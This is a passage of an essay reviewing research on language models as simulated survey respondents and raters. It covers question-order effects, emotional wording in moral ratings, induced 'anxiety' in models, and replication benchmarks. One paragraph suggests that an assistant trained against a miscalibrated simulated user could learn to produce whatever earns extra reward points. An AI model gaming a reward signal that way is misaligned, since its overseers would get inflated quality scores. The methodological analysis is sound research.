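| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Each man's rating moved towards the other's, which is assimilation, and the gap between them shrank from 18 points to 3.

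The share of people who trusted one of the two men but not the other barely changed with question order, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. In 2014 a team led by the psychologist Zheng Wang reported that the share of people who answer two questions differently is nearly the same in both orders across 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys. This regularity is known as the QQ equality, short for "quantum question".

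In symbols, let A be the question about Clinton and B the one about Gore. Write p_AB for probabilities when A comes first and p_BA for probabilities when B comes first. Then

q = [p_AB(A yes, B no) + p_AB(A no, B yes)] − [p_BA(A yes, B no) + p_BA(A no, B yes)]

and the QQ equality is q = 0. Each bracket is the probability that the two answers disagree. Nothing in probability theory forces the brackets to be equal, because different people answered in each order. The equality also doesn't require the order of the questions to be harmless. In the Gallup poll, q was only about 0.004 in size even though both ratings moved by 7 or 8 points.

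The name comes from a model based on the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which answering the first question changes the state from which a person answers the second. The model doesn't require quantum processes in the brain. It predicts q = 0 exactly, with no adjustable parameters, which is why the 72 datasets attracted attention. Kang shows that much more ordinary mechanisms also predict q = 0.

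The simplest is repetition. Suppose people answer the first question normally and then, with probability r, give the same answer to the second. Otherwise they answer the second as they would have if it had come first. Clinton's rating in second place is then

r × 0.68 + (1 − r) × 0.50 = 0.50 + 0.18r

and Gore's is 0.68 − 0.18r. Clinton's observed 57% requires r = 0.39 and Gore's 60% requires r = 0.44. With r = 0.4, the model predicts 57% and 61%, so it reproduces both shifts well.

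It does worse on disagreement. The two answers can differ only when the person doesn't repeat the first, which happens with probability 0.6. Unrelated answers differ with probability 0.50 × 0.32 + 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.50. The predicted disagreement is therefore 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 in both orders, while the observed figure is about 0.22. The QQ equality still holds exactly, because the prediction is the same in both orders. Raising r to 0.55 would bring disagreement down to 0.22 and would move each rating by 10 points instead of 7 or 8. A single poll can't exclude a 10-point shift, because the margin of error on a shift is about 6 points with 500 people in each half.

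The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that opinions of the two men were otherwise unrelated. Someone who trusted Clinton was presumably more likely to trust his vice president. Suppose the public consisted of two equal groups. In one, 25% trust Clinton and 43% trust Gore when asked about him first, and in the other the figures are 75% and 93%. The averages are still 50% and 68%, and repetition with r = 0.4 produces the same shifts as before. Unrelated answers would now differ with probability 0.465 in the first group and 0.285 in the second, so the predicted disagreement is

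0.6 × (0.465 + 0.285) / 2 = 0.225

which is almost exactly what Gallup found. Repetition in a divided public therefore fits both the shifts and the disagreement, without any quantum mathematics.

Repetition is not necessarily the right explanation for people. If people repeated themselves at the same rate in every survey, the shifts would be proportional to the gap between the two first-place ratings, which was 18 points here. Kang reports that this prediction fails across many pairs of questions in the human data, where the correlation is only 0.04. The QQ equality can't test this prediction because repetition satisfies the equality at any value of r.

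A simulated user that copied its previous answer some of the time would also pass the QQ test, and it might show human-sized shifts on a well-chosen pair of questions. Testing pairs with small and large gaps would reveal the copying, because the shifts would grow with the gap.

### When a model is almost certain

Kang then applied the QQ test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. Of the 18 question pairs, ten came from past surveys, three had the names changed and five were new. Kang read off the probability the model assigned to each of the two permitted answers instead of collecting many answers.

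For each pair, Kang asked the first question and recorded the probability of each answer. Kang then entered each possible answer into the conversation in turn, asked the second question and recorded the probabilities again. Weighting these probabilities by those of the first answers gives the probability of every combination of answers. Kang repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order and, for 13 of the pairs, with the answers' A and B labels swapped.

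The model satisfied the QQ equality to within 0.02 on 5 pairs and violated it on 13. But for 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the recorded probabilities were above 0.99 for one of the answers, which Kang calls saturation. Telling the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the original survey made little difference, and seven of the eight pairs tested that way were saturated.

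A saturated model can pass the test trivially. For one pair of questions, the model had a 39% chance of answering yes to both and a 61% chance of answering no to both when they were asked in one order. In the other order, it always answered no to both. The two answers never disagreed in either order, so q was zero, even though the probability of a yes fell by 39 points.

Saturation also makes effect ratios hard to interpret. One of Kang's pairs appears to be the Clinton and Gore question. Coming second lowered the model's rating of Clinton by 28 points and raised its rating of Gore by 46. Among people, it raised Clinton's rating by 7 points and lowered Gore's by 8. The effect ratios would be about −4 and −6, a large effect in the wrong direction. But q changed from −0.56 to +0.92 when Kang swapped the letters that stood for the answers, so the ratios depend on an arbitrary choice of letters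 as well as on the order of the questions.

The pairs with changed names test whether models reproduce famous results from their training data. When Kang replaced Clinton and Gore with Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, the model's total shift hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.80. On another pair, changing the names reduced it from 0.98 to zero. Kang had decided in advance to treat differences above 0.3 on at least two of the three pairs as a warning sign of memorization, and only this pair exceeded that threshold. Three pairs are too few to establish whether the model memorized the results, and a model can also answer differently about different politicians.

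Kang's main conclusion is that a model's probability of giving an answer measures something different from the share of people who give it. When 50% of a sample trust Clinton, each person may be quite sure of their answer. When a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "yes", that represents a single undecided respondent. Drawing a thousand answers from the model is like asking that respondent the same question a thousand times. The answers vary, but not because they come from people with different politics, memories and habits.

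A simulated respondent who is nearly certain can therefore be realistic, since many individuals would answer the same way every time, but one such respondent can't stand in for the public. Asking for "an average adult American" doesn't help, because when half of a country trusts Clinton, the split comes from differences between people, which a single average person doesn't have. A better approach is to build many respondents who differ from one another, as Kim and Cho did, and check that their answers spread out as people's do. The differences also have to be realistic, because a panel of stereotypes can give varied but wrong answers.

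Saturation may be less severe in other models or with other answer formats. Kang tested one small model that had to choose between two answers, and suggests that training to follow instructions may encourage such decisive responses. A simulated user can show a small change more easily on an 11-point scale.

If saturation occurs in ratings, an average effect ratio could hide it. Suppose a cheerful opening raises people's ratings by 0.2 points on every reply. A simulated user might ignore the opening on four replies out of five and add one point on the fifth. The average shift is 0.2 in both cases, so the effect ratio is 1. But during training, the assistant could learn which kinds of reply earn the extra point and produce more of them. A test of simulated ratings should report the spread of shifts across replies as well as the average.

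### Specific and general questions about wellbeing

None of these experiments tests the best-known order effect in research on life satisfaction, which involves asking about one part of life, such as marriage or dating, before asking about life as a whole. Williams and colleagues included 11 questions on happiness and wellbeing, but they presented each question separately and did not report the wellbeing results for the flipped scales. Kim and Cho changed the order of a questionnaire about media and technology, and Sandhan and colleagues used personality tests.

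The experiments suggest what could go wrong. Suppose a simulated respondent copied its marriage rating onto the question about life with probability 0.4, and the two ratings were otherwise unrelated, with the same average and spread. The correlation between them would rise from 0 to 0.4, but the average rating wouldn't change. This pattern would resemble the early student experiments more than the later research.

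A proper test would need many different personas, because a correlation can't be measured from one respondent who always gives the same rating. It would also have to allow for correlations that are wrong before the questions are reordered. Williams and colleagues measured which survey answers rise and fall together across their ten groups and compared that pattern with the one among real respondents. The two patterns correlated at 0.16 for the prompted model and 0.09 for versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real respondents. The same personas would therefore have to answer in both orders, and the change in their correlation would have to match the change in a human sample that answered the same two questionnaires.

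## Emotional wording and moral ratings

The survey experiments varied the wording and order of questions, but not emotion. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added an emotion to short accounts of things people had done, asked seven language models to rate how acceptable the behavior was, and had four people rate some of the same accounts. It is probably the closest existing test of how emotion affects model ratings that also includes human raters.

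But the emotion belongs to the person in the account, not the rater. A judge's poor sleep or a defendant's tears could change the sentence, but only the first would be a mood effect.

### "Feeling joy"

The accounts came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Saim and Jiang used 4,678 situations without broad agreement that the behavior was acceptable. For each one, GPT-5.1 picked a positive and a negative emotion from a list of twelve and wrote one version of the text with each. In one account, the narrator buys a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. The positive version begins "Feeling joy" and the negative version begins "Feeling remorse". The act stays the same, and neither version gives a reason for the feeling.

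The models rated every version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The shift is the emotional version's rating minus the original's. Each effect ratio below is a model's shift divided by the average shift of the four people, who rated 100 of the situations.

| Rater | Shift, positive emotion | Effect ratio | Shift, negative emotion | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
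| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | 6.1 | −1.15 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | 4.6 | −0.52 | −2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | 4.0 | +0.12 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | 3.2 | +0.15 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | 2.4 | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | 0.6 | −0.24 | −1.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.6 | −0.17 | −0.7 |
| Four people | +0.20 | | +0.25 | |

Positive emotions raised the ratings of six models and of the human participants. Negative emotions lowered the ratings of five models but slightly raised those of the participants. Only GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B gave higher ratings in both cases, as the participants did, but their ratings rose more than the participants' for positive emotions and less for negative ones. Gemini-3-Flash's ratings fell slightly in both cases.

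### Four people are a weak yardstick

The ratios look more precise than they are. The four people's individual shifts for positive emotions were +0.31, +0.47, −0.05 and +0.08. Dividing Qwen-3-8B's shift by each of these gives ratios of 3.9, 2.6, −24 and 15. This spread comes entirely from differences among the four people's small shifts, since the model's shift is the same in each ratio.

For negative emotions, the individual shifts ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. Treating the four as a random sample of people gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.17 to +0.57 for positive emotions and −0.50 to +0.99 for negative ones. Both intervals include zero, so even the sign of the ratios is uncertain.

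Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B fall outside those intervals for positive emotions, so they probably do overreact. For negative emotions, Qwen-3-8B is far outside and Llama-3.1-8B is just past the edge. The other five models, including GPT-5.1 despite its ratio of −1.0, are compatible with what a larger group of people might do. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts. That seems right for Qwen-3-8B, but four people are too few to establish it for the models with small shifts.

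Within the Qwen and Llama families, the smaller model shifted more on average, so a developer who picks a small model to save money may get a simulated user whose ratings are more sensitive to emotional wording. A model with a small average shift can still be sensitive to emotion. Gemini-3-Flash's shift for positive emotions averaged −0.12 with a standard deviation of 1.09, so many individual ratings moved by a point or more, but the changes largely canceled out.

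Models also differ widely when the emotion is in a user's messages. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compares six commercial models giving advice to users who are about to make a premature decision. Distress in the user's messages raised Gemini Pro's endorsement of the decision by 22.6 points, while Claude Opus's endorsement fell by 3.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

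### Emotion as evidence about the act

Some emotions shifted ratings in the opposite direction from what their pleasantness would suggest. Remorse raised acceptability ratings in most models, and relief often lowered them. When Saim and Jiang excluded these two emotions, Qwen-3-30B's average shift for negative emotions went from +0.15 to −0.38 and GPT-OSS-20B's from +0.12 to −0.04. With this exclusion, all seven models rated behavior lower on average when a negative emotion accompanied it.

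These exceptions make sense if the emotion is evidence about the act. Someone who feels relieved presumably expected trouble, which suggests they knew the act was questionable. Someone who feels remorse has at least admitted a fault. Remorse also raised the ratings of all four people, so it may account for part of their surprising +0.25.

Compassion produced the largest increases in the models' ratings, probably because it suggests a good motive. One of the four sentence patterns states the motive directly, with "Out of" followed by the emotion. A parent who cuts off a teenager's internet access out of compassion has arguably done something different from one who does it out of anger, and giving both the same score would ignore that difference.

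GPT-5.1 chose emotions that suited each situation, which also weakens comparisons between emotions. Remorse may have ended up in situations where an apology helps most. Assigning emotions to situations at random would separate the effect of remorse from the effect of the situation.

In a second test, the difference between good and bad claims was clearer. Saim and Jiang used 1,008 claims about what a person deserves, in groups of four near-identical sentences. In one group, the narrator expects dinner from a boyfriend, which is reasonable on an anniversary but unreasonable as a reward for cheating on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotions to all four sentences in a group, so the models should still have rated the reasonable claims higher. With a negative emotion, the order reversed in 20% of the groups for Llama-3.1-8B, 19% for Qwen-3-8B and 3% for GPT-5.1.

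This result is worrying for the small models, although some reversals may be ordinary variation between ratings. There are also no human ratings of these claims. What matters for training is whether a bad claim with a pleasant emotion is rated above a good claim with no emotion, which is a slightly different comparison.

### The rater's own mood

Saim and Jiang connect their results to the theory that people use their own mood as information when they judge something. In 79% of situations, Qwen-3-8B's ratings moved in the direction that Saim and Jiang derive from this theory. But the theory is about the mood of the person judging, and reading a joyful narrator doesn't necessarily make that person joyful. For example, many people would be less happy after reading a stranger's cheerful account of disowning their foster parents.

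The prompt may have exaggerated the shifts. It presented all three versions of an account together, and told the model to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added" and to write a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. Those instructions strongly imply that the emotion should matter.

The people also rated all three versions. That may have made them notice the added words and discount them, much as a remark about the weather removed the effect of rain in the 1983 telephone experiment. It could also have encouraged them to look for differences. A real user sees only one version of a reply, so a better test would show each rater only one. It would also need a version with a neutral addition, such as "On Tuesday", to check whether extra words alone change the rating.

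To separate the effects of mood and content, a study would also need to give half of the human and simulated raters some unrelated bad news, such as lost luggage, before they see the accounts.

### Anxious models

Several studies have tried to induce emotions in the model itself. The best known is *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023). The team gave twelve models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire and kept the six whose answers stayed reasonably stable when the questions were rephrased or the options reordered. They then placed a text of about 100 words before each question, describing either something that causes anxiety or a neutral fact. All six models scored higher after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones.

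A second task was unrelated to the anxious text. In one example, the models read that a grandfather and grandson were trying to book an Uber, and had to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The story didn't include this information, so Coda-Forno and colleagues counted any answer other than "not enough information" as biased.

Compared with no text, anxious texts multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9, and neutral texts multiplied them by about 2.0. These estimates come from a regression that also includes the questionnaire score, and texts that produced higher anxiety scores were associated with somewhat more bias. Even so, most of the increase seems to come from having any text at all. Without the neutral condition, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of anxiety. People in this study answered only the questionnaire and didn't read the anxious texts or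 take the bias test, so the ratio of the model's effect to a human effect can't be calculated.

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) used longer and more upsetting texts. Without these texts, GPT-4 scored 30.8 on a state anxiety scale from 20 to 80. After first-person accounts of traumatic experiences, such as a car accident or an ambush, its average score was 67.8. Adding a relaxation exercise after the account lowered the average to 44.4.

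No people took part, and the model rated only its own supposed state. In a mood experiment with people, these ratings would be the manipulation check, which confirms, for example, that a sad film made participants sad before the main measurement begins. A model can also pass this check easily. If it agrees with "I am tense" right after reading a first-person account of an ambush, it may be continuing in the narrator's voice.

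Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, exposed 553 people to positive or negative stories, which changed their mood. With a language model, they instead altered its internal activations, which shifted its answers to a depression questionnaire. The people and the model therefore received different treatments, and neither rated an unrelated product or reply.

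### Pretending to be afraid

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, including Norbert Schwarz, 2026) comes closest to giving a simulated rater a mood and then asking for an unrelated rating. The team induced emotions either by prompting the model to pretend to feel an emotion, such as fear, or by steering, which adds numbers to the model's internal activations to push its text towards that emotion.

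In a task that offered a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, Qwen3-4B normally took whichever option paid more on average. When the prompt asked for even mild fear, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds. Fear makes people more cautious too, but not to that extent. The model's written reasoning suggests why, since it includes the statement that the user wants the model to act frightened, followed by an attempt to work out what a frightened person would choose. Steering produced smaller and less reliable shifts, and the model's choices still depended on the size of the payoff.

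Tak and colleagues also had models read short stories about wrongdoing and rate statements about blame or punishment on a five-point scale. Both methods of inducing disgust raised condemnation, and anger raised the punishment the models recommended. The emotion came from outside the story, so these results are much closer to a mood effect than anything in Saim and Jiang's experiment.

But the researchers compared the models with published human studies instead of giving people the same test, and psychologists dispute how large and reliable the effect of disgust on moral judgment is. A model that matches those studies may be reproducing the literature. In the ultimatum game, a player can reject an unfair split of money, leaving both players with nothing. Most models rejected more offers in the sadness and disgust conditions, as people do in published studies. Tak and colleagues suggest that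 the models may be reproducing the literature here too.

The models' results can't all come from repeating published findings, though. Angry people in earlier research recommended less help for welfare recipients, while many of the models recommended more when simulating anger.

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) induced emotions without naming them. They had the model write a short scene that would make someone angry, happy, sad or anxious, and kept the scene in the conversation as the model's own experience. The model then played 100 rounds of a card game with four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money overall. On average, the emotion had no stable effect on how well the models played. Anger made one small Qwen model settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, but GPT-oss-20b settled later.

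The human figures come from a 2008 study that used the same game and a similar procedure, and found that happy people improved faster early on. The comparison is fairer than most, although people and models weren't tested in the same experiment. Ho and colleagues ran 18 games per configuration, so they could also have missed an effect as small as the one Yap and colleagues found for mood and life satisfaction (d = 0.15).

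The two studies suggest that models react strongly to an instruction to feel something and weakly to a scene that only implies the feeling, though the tasks differ too much to be sure. If this holds, a persona described as "in a terrible mood" would exaggerate mood effects, while one whose day went badly would show little effect. The weather experiment suggested the reverse for people.

### Asking about feelings first

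*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated participants run on four models, using the same test for both. Each participant watched a player divide 30 points with someone else and could then spend up to 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out that player's earnings. Only some participants rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before deciding.

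Reporting their feelings made people more likely to punish. Liu and colleagues found a small effect (d = 0.19) when they compared reporting feelings with solving a math problem on the same kind of grid. Their regression implies that reporting feelings roughly doubled people's odds of punishing compared with no report. Reporting feelings multiplied the odds by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and far more for the older GPT-3.5. For o3-mini, the effect was about the same as for people.

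The anger in this game comes from the unfair split, so it is part of what the participant is judging and not a passing mood. The experiment isolates an order effect, in which a question about feelings changes the decision that follows. This effect is larger in three of the four models than in people. Some simulated users update a written emotion score before they rate the assistant. That step alone could make their ratings more emotional than those of people, who usually rate a reply without anyone asking how they feel.

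## Classic psychology experiments rerun with simulated participants

The punishment game compared people and models on a single effect. Other researchers have rerun dozens of published experiments, which gives a better idea of how often simulated participants reproduce the direction and size of an effect. These experiments mostly cover reasoning, fairness, persuasion and social judgment. They provide little direct evidence about mood, but a simulated user that gets most other effects wrong is unlikely to get mood effects right.

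### HumanStudy-Bench

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), Liu, Shang and colleagues present HumanStudy-Bench, a set of 12 published studies that language models can take part in. It includes Tversky and Kahneman's choice-framing problems, Asch's work on first impressions and several bargaining games. The team scored only the 45 hypotheses that later, independent research on people supports. None of the studies tests mood. One gives participants a high or low number before they estimate a quantity, which resembles priming, and Asch's study changes the order of traits in a description.

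Ten models played the participants, each with four kinds of prompt. The first gave the model no information about who it was. The second told it to act as a human participant, the third added an age, gender and background, and the fourth also added an invented life story. Each combination of model and prompt produced 6,588 simulated participants.

The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether people and simulated participants lead to the same conclusion. For each statistical test, the benchmark turns the human result into the probabilities that the effect is positive (h₊), negative (h₋) or absent (h₀), and does the same for the simulated result (a₊, a₋, a₀). The score is the probability that the two conclusions match:

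PAS = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

Suppose the human data imply a 95% chance of a positive effect and a 5% chance of no effect, while the simulated data imply a 10% chance of a positive effect, 10% of a negative effect and 80% of no effect. The score is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.135. A simulation that left all three possibilities equally likely would score 0.33.

The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) compares the sizes of the effects:

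ECS = 1 − MSE / V

MSE is the average squared difference between the simulated and human effects, in standardized units. V is the value MSE would take if the two sets of effects were unrelated. A perfect match scores 1, and a simulation with unrelated effects scores about 0.

Liu and colleagues also calculated what a rerun with real people would score if the published results were exactly right.

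| Score | Lowest of 40 combinations | Highest | Rerun with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS (same conclusion) | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| ECS (same size) | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

When people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction matched, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, and simulations exaggerated effects more often than they understated them.

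In one study, students rated the average student as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. The typical simulated gap was 0.63 points, or 0.37 times the human one. In another, participants judged whether a company chairman intended a side effect that he had known about. Among people, 82% said he did when the side effect was harmful and 23% when it was helpful. The typical simulated figures were 95.7% and 0%, a gap about 1.6 times the human one. In the framing problem, people switched from the safe option to the gamble when the wording emphasized losses instead of gains, while the models often chose the safe option under both wordings.

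GPT-5 Nano, instructed only to act as a human participant, had the highest ECS. Its simulated effects had about the right average size and spread, but their correlation with the human effects was only about 0.30. Some were far too large and others far too small, so multiplying them all by a constant would not correct them.

The comparison may be somewhat harsh, because published human effects are often too large. *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* (2017) reports that effects in one major replication project were half the size of the originals. The original framing effect in HumanStudy-Bench is 1.05 in standardized units, while a later meta-analysis found 0.31, so a simulation that matched the original exactly would overstate the later estimate more than threefold. Most of the ten models are also small or inexpensive, and stronger models might score higher.

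### Invented life stories and real interviews

Telling a model to act as a human participant didn't help on average. It noticeably improved agreement on 15 of the 45 hypotheses and reduced it on another 15. Adding an age, gender and background raised the average PAS by 0.034, but that gain could disappear with a different set of studies. Adding a life story made no difference on average, but it helped on 15 hypotheses and hurt on 11. With a life story, Gemini 3 Flash's score on reasoning tasks rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while its score on strategic games fell from 0.45 to 0.20.

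A detailed biography may therefore make a simulated user seem more lifelike without making its reactions more human. But the biographies in HumanStudy-Bench were fictional, and facts about real people seem to help more. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had them complete surveys and five experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 then played each participant in the same experiments.

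When the model was given only a person's demographics, its standardized effects were typically 8.2 times as large as the human ones. With the person's interview and survey answers, they were 4.9 times as large. One experiment had almost no effect on people (d = 0.04, not statistically significant). The simulation produced significant effects of 0.23 with demographics alone and −0.16, in the opposite direction, with survey answers alone. With the interviews, the effect was not significant.

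Even the lower figure is a serious problem for anyone planning an experiment. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who relied on an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit about 1/24 of the people required.

### Larger collections

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 psychology and management experiments using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. According to Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The simulated effects were often larger than the human ones.

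These success rates look much better than those in HumanStudy-Bench, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations. A significant simulated effect is therefore weak evidence that people show any effect. Its direction is more informative, because a model that produced significant effects 83% of the time but in random directions would match only about 42% of the human findings. Some of the original null results may also reflect real effects that the studies were too small to detect.

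Interactions were even harder to reproduce in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which reran experiments on the effects of media. The simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 27% of the interactions. Several of the best-known findings about mood and context are interactions. In the 1983 telephone experiment, rain lowered ratings only when the caller didn't mention the weather, and Gallup's political questions lowered life ratings only among people unhappy with the country's direction. A simulated user could reproduce the average effect but not the conditions under which it occurs.

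Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) report the most encouraging result in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 476 effects. The predicted effects correlated with the actual ones at 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. But the predicted effects were too large, and Cummins (2025) notes in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* that they had to be scaled down.

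Newer and larger models usually do better. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers nine experiments on business decisions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters failed to reproduce six of them, while one with 72 billion reproduced seven. Hoq and Weninger found a similar pattern in an experiment where 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half of them saw an AI-generated label beside each headline, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Three models then stood in for these participants and rated the same headlines.

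| Model | Effect ratio for the label | Effect ratio for political agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 8 | 0 |

The first column compares standardized effects, estimated from the share of variation in ratings that the label explained. The second compares differences in raw points. People rated headlines that suited their own politics about half a point higher than headlines that suited the other side. GPT-5.2's results were close to people's on both measures. Llama, the smallest model, showed a much larger label effect than people did and no effect of politics.

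### Priming in Many Labs 2

If simulated participants simply repeat the psychology literature, they should reproduce famous findings that failed when researchers retested them on people. This can be checked using the 28 experiments in Many Labs 2. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) reran 14 of them on GPT-4o and three small open models, collecting 1,000 responses for each setup. Nine of the 14 had replicated in people and five had not.

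Two of the 14 experiments involve priming. In one, a passage calls people either "consumers" or "individuals", and the word "consumers" makes them trust others less to save water. This effect replicated in people. In the other, a passage describes a natural event as orderly or random. The orderly version supposedly makes people keener to pursue their goals, but this effect did not replicate. Another experiment asks about relationship satisfaction either before or after life satisfaction, and Many Labs 2 found no significant difference between the orders.

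The models' results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are. The table gives the effects at a temperature of 0.5. A positive number means the effect was in the same direction as in the original study, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Experiment | In people | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consumers" and trust (d) | Replicated | 0.59* | 0.30* | 0.06 | −0.13* |
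| Orderly event and goals (d) | Failed | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Relationship question first (q) | Failed | −1.08* | −0.50* | −0.33* | −0.85* |

Two of the four models reproduced the priming effect that people show, and none showed the one that failed to replicate. At other temperatures, GPT-4o and Qwen each showed a small but significant effect of the orderly passage once.

For the question-order study, the q in the table is the change in the correlation between the two answers, on a transformed scale. The original study found a higher correlation when the relationship question came first, but all four models showed a lower one. GPT-4o's change is as large as, for example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.02. The models also didn't match the people in the replication. However, each set of responses came from one model with no personas, so the correlations reflect random variation in that model's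 answers, not differences between people.

Many Labs 2 also retested temperature priming. The original study found that words related to heat strengthened belief in global warming (d = 0.31), but the replication found d = −0.03. Saynova and colleagues didn't include this experiment, so their results don't show whether models would reproduce it.

Across all 15 combinations of model and temperature, the models reproduced a finding that had failed to replicate only eight times, but GPT-4o produced five of these. In one original study, people preferred a kiss from a film star to $50 more often when the chance of getting either was small. Many Labs 2 found the opposite, but GPT-4o matched the original result at every temperature.

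The models also missed many effects that people show. At its best setting, GPT-4o reproduced four of the seven replicable findings for which it gave usable answers. The models may therefore have failed to reproduce findings that don't replicate in people partly because they often fail to reproduce findings of any kind. Between 40% and 80% of the effects that GPT-4o reproduced had replicated in people, depending on the temperature setting. Picking at random from the 14 studies would give 64%.

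### Why simulated effects are too large

Standardized effects are inflated partly because a model's answers vary too little, which is the easiest cause to demonstrate. At the two lowest temperatures, Saynova and colleagues found 12 effects larger than 4, including one of 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies it replicated exceeded 2. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 reduced Llama's "consumers" effect from 0.78 to 0.01.

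Low variation can't explain all of the inflation. In the demographic simulations of Park and colleagues, survey answers had 70% of the human spread, which would inflate a standardized effect by a factor of about 1.4 (1/0.70). In the experiments, they found a factor of 8.2. Unless the experimental answers varied much less than the survey answers, most of the inflation must have another cause.

A model may also recognize the published study and repeat its reported effect, even if that effect was exaggerated. GPT-4o's response to the film-star problem fits this explanation. However, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), the published version of the study by Hewitt and colleagues, reports that correlations stayed high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. The model can't have seen those results in training, so recognition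 is not necessary for good predictions, though it may still contribute to the inflation. Recognition might also hide an effect if a model has learned that the two versions of the framing problem are equivalent and therefore answers both the same way.

The remaining explanation is that the model infers what the experimenter expects. A prompt that describes someone and then mentions a single striking detail suggests that the detail should matter. People also guess at the purpose of experiments, but they may be distracted, indifferent or unwilling to cooperate. Llama's very large reaction to the credibility labels would fit this explanation, since a small model might treat "Inaccurate" almost as an instruction to give a low score. But it would fit equally well if the model simply gives labels too much weight, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

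One experiment could separate the three causes. Researchers would rerun a published study and run a new one with a similar effect in people, giving people and models the same materials. Half of each group would also read a false statement about which result the researchers expect.

| Cause of the inflation | What the experiment would show |
|---|---|
| Answers vary too little | The models' effects are too large in standardized units but about right in raw points |
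| The model recognizes the study | The inflation in raw points appears in the published study but not in the new one |
| The model infers what the experimenter expects | The false statement changes the models' effects much more than people's |

There could be more than one cause, and the size of each change would show how much each cause contributes. For a simulated user, the same test could use a cheerful opening and a false note saying that cheerful replies usually get lower ratings.

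### Validation and rankings

Hullman and colleagues argue that even if simulated answers resemble human ones in one set of experiments, that doesn't justify replacing people in the next. They argue that the replacement is safe only if the model didn't see the relevant experiments in training and its errors don't change the quantity of interest. Outsiders usually can't verify the first condition for commercial models. Even small errors can violate the second, because they can correlate with whatever the researcher is varying. In one demonstration they cite, a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

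Results also depend on the setup. Cummins reran a published simulation with 66 reasonable combinations of model, settings and prompt, and the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tried several setups and reported only the best one could make a simulation look more faithful than it is.

Hullman and colleagues recommend collecting some human answers and using them to correct the simulated ones. In its simplest form,

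corrected effect = simulated effect in a large sample + (human effect − simulated effect) in a smaller shared sample

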